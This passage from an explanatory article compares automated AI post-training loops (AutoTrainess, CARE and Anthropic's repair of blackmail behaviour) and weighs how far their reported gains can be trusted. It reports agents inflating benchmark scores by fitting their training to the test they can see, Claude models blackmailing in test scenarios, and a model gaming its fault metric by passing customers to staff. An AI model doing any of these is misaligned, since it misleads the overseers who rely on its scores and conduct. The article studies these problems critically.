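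In the recorded runs, scores rose most often when the agent made the training look more like the test. They rose in 8 of the 26 rounds in which it chose data similar to the benchmark and in 7 of the 31 in which it changed the conversation template, but in only 1 of the 35 that used preference optimization. Each round could include several changes, so these counts don't show which one caused an improvement.

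### How far to trust the gains

Yu and colleagues tested AutoTrainess on PostTrainBench, which other researchers designed to measure how well agents train language models. An agent gets ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small model on one of seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health. The table gives weighted averages across the seven benchmarks and four small models. Codex and OpenCode are programs that let a language model work on a computer.

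| Agent | Ordinary command line | AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The untrained models scored 7.5, and the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions scored 51.1. The best agent closed about 45% of that gap with AutoTrainess, compared with 36% using the ordinary command line. AutoTrainess supplies instructions and tools based on human experience, so the improvement comes from giving the agent human methods to follow.

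It is less clear which of those methods matter. Qwen3-4B, one of the small models, scored 32.6 with all the tools and 26.7 with none. But it scored 24.0 when Yu and colleagues removed only the evaluation tools, and 20.2 when they removed only the training tools. Either the remaining tools lower the score when used without the others, or scores vary too much between runs for these comparisons to be reliable.

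The agent also evaluates its versions on the target benchmark, and the 15 examples it reads include the correct answers. The mathematics benchmark, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. If each evaluation covers all of them, three random samples of 15 would show the agent about 26. The rules require it to remove leaked test questions from its training data, but it can still target the topics and formats it has seen. By contrast, Anthropic's automated researchers never saw the questions in their target benchmarks.

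Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios modelled on the blackmail test lowered misbehaviour on that test but not on a broader automated audit, so a good test result can give false reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in other ways, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 support the same conclusion, since the version trained on ethical advice did best on the audit.

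Anthropic now looks for repairs that also work on tests unlike the training data, which is a stronger check.

CARE has evidence from real customers as well as offline tests. Its student model has 31 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma. Keeta wants to use it in place of GPT-5.4. Version 0 was trained on GPT-5.4's past conversations, and each later version has gone through one more round of the loop than the one before.

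The offline test has 559 simulated cases. The student passes a case only if it follows the required steps and the records show the right outcome, so claiming to have issued a refund isn't enough. The bad-case rate is the share of these conversations in which the inspection confirms a fault. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings with four or five stars, and it is compared with GPT-5.4's over the same period.

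| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad-case rate | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The clearest improvement is in the bad-case rate, which is also the measure closest to the training. The same inspection procedure finds the failures that the student learns from and grades the student's retest, although on different conversations. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well the procedure's verdicts agree with those of people who speak the languages involved. The human-labelled sample in the validation protocol would help measure that agreement.

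The team also chose version 5 from four variants by their scores on this test. That favours a lucky result, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because even the worst variant had 16 bad cases, compared with about 23 for version 4.

The evidence on the other measures is weaker. Version 5 passed only about six more simulated cases than version 0, which could be chance. Its lead over GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction isn't statistically significant either. Judging from the reported p-value, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 points worse to 6 points better.

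Similar quality may be enough for Keeta. Jiang and colleagues report that the median reply takes 28% less time and that replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per order by 70.5%. That figure excludes the costs of research and additional operations staff.

### What counts as a failure

In each case, the loop depends on a standard set by people. CARE evaluates replies against Keeta's rules for refunds, cancellations and other requests. Managers can change those rules at any time, so a reply that was right last month may now be wrong. The training data therefore include the rules that applied when each failure occurred, so that the student learns to follow the rules it is given instead of memorising one version.

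Anthropic judges Claude against its constitution, and its researchers had to decide how to interpret the failures they found. They treated blackmail as a sign of a wider problem in Claude's behaviour, so they didn't accept a fix that worked only on similar scenarios. For a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak, they think it is sensible to train directly on that fault. In AutoTrainess, whoever chooses the benchmark makes this kind of judgment.

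### Which trade-offs are acceptable

CARE has an explicit rule for weighing different kinds of quality. If *A* is the percentage of simulated cases passed and *R* is the bad-case rate, a version's combined score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[A + (100 - R)].$$

A new version must score at least as high as the current one. Version 5 passed 1.07 percentage points fewer cases than version 4, but its bad-case rate was 2.14 points lower, so it met the condition. If the team had given *A* more than twice as much weight as *R*, version 5 would have failed. The team can't determine from the data whether a resolved complaint is worth more to the company than a conversation without a fault.

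One of CARE's experiments shows why such a rule is needed. When the team trained version 4 by preference optimization on the same corrections, the resulting model had a bad-case rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than version 5's. But it had few opportunities to make mistakes because it transferred customers to human staff in its first reply, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. A loop that only minimised bad cases would have selected this model over version 5.

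### When to stop

AutoTrainess stops after ten hours, whatever the state of the model. CARE has no natural end because the rules keep changing, so people decide on each release. A version that passes the offline check first serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves the rest, and then a person must approve it. The previous version stays available in case of problems. At Anthropic, researchers apply a promising repair to a large training run and watch for unexpected effects. They also set the audit and the grounds for rejection in the experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early Claude Opus 4.8.

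The companies differ on how much of the loop should remain outside the model's control. MiniMax expects future systems to coordinate data, training and evaluation without human involvement. Jiang and colleagues would let the student propose its own corrections but keep inspection, diagnosis and verification independent of the student.
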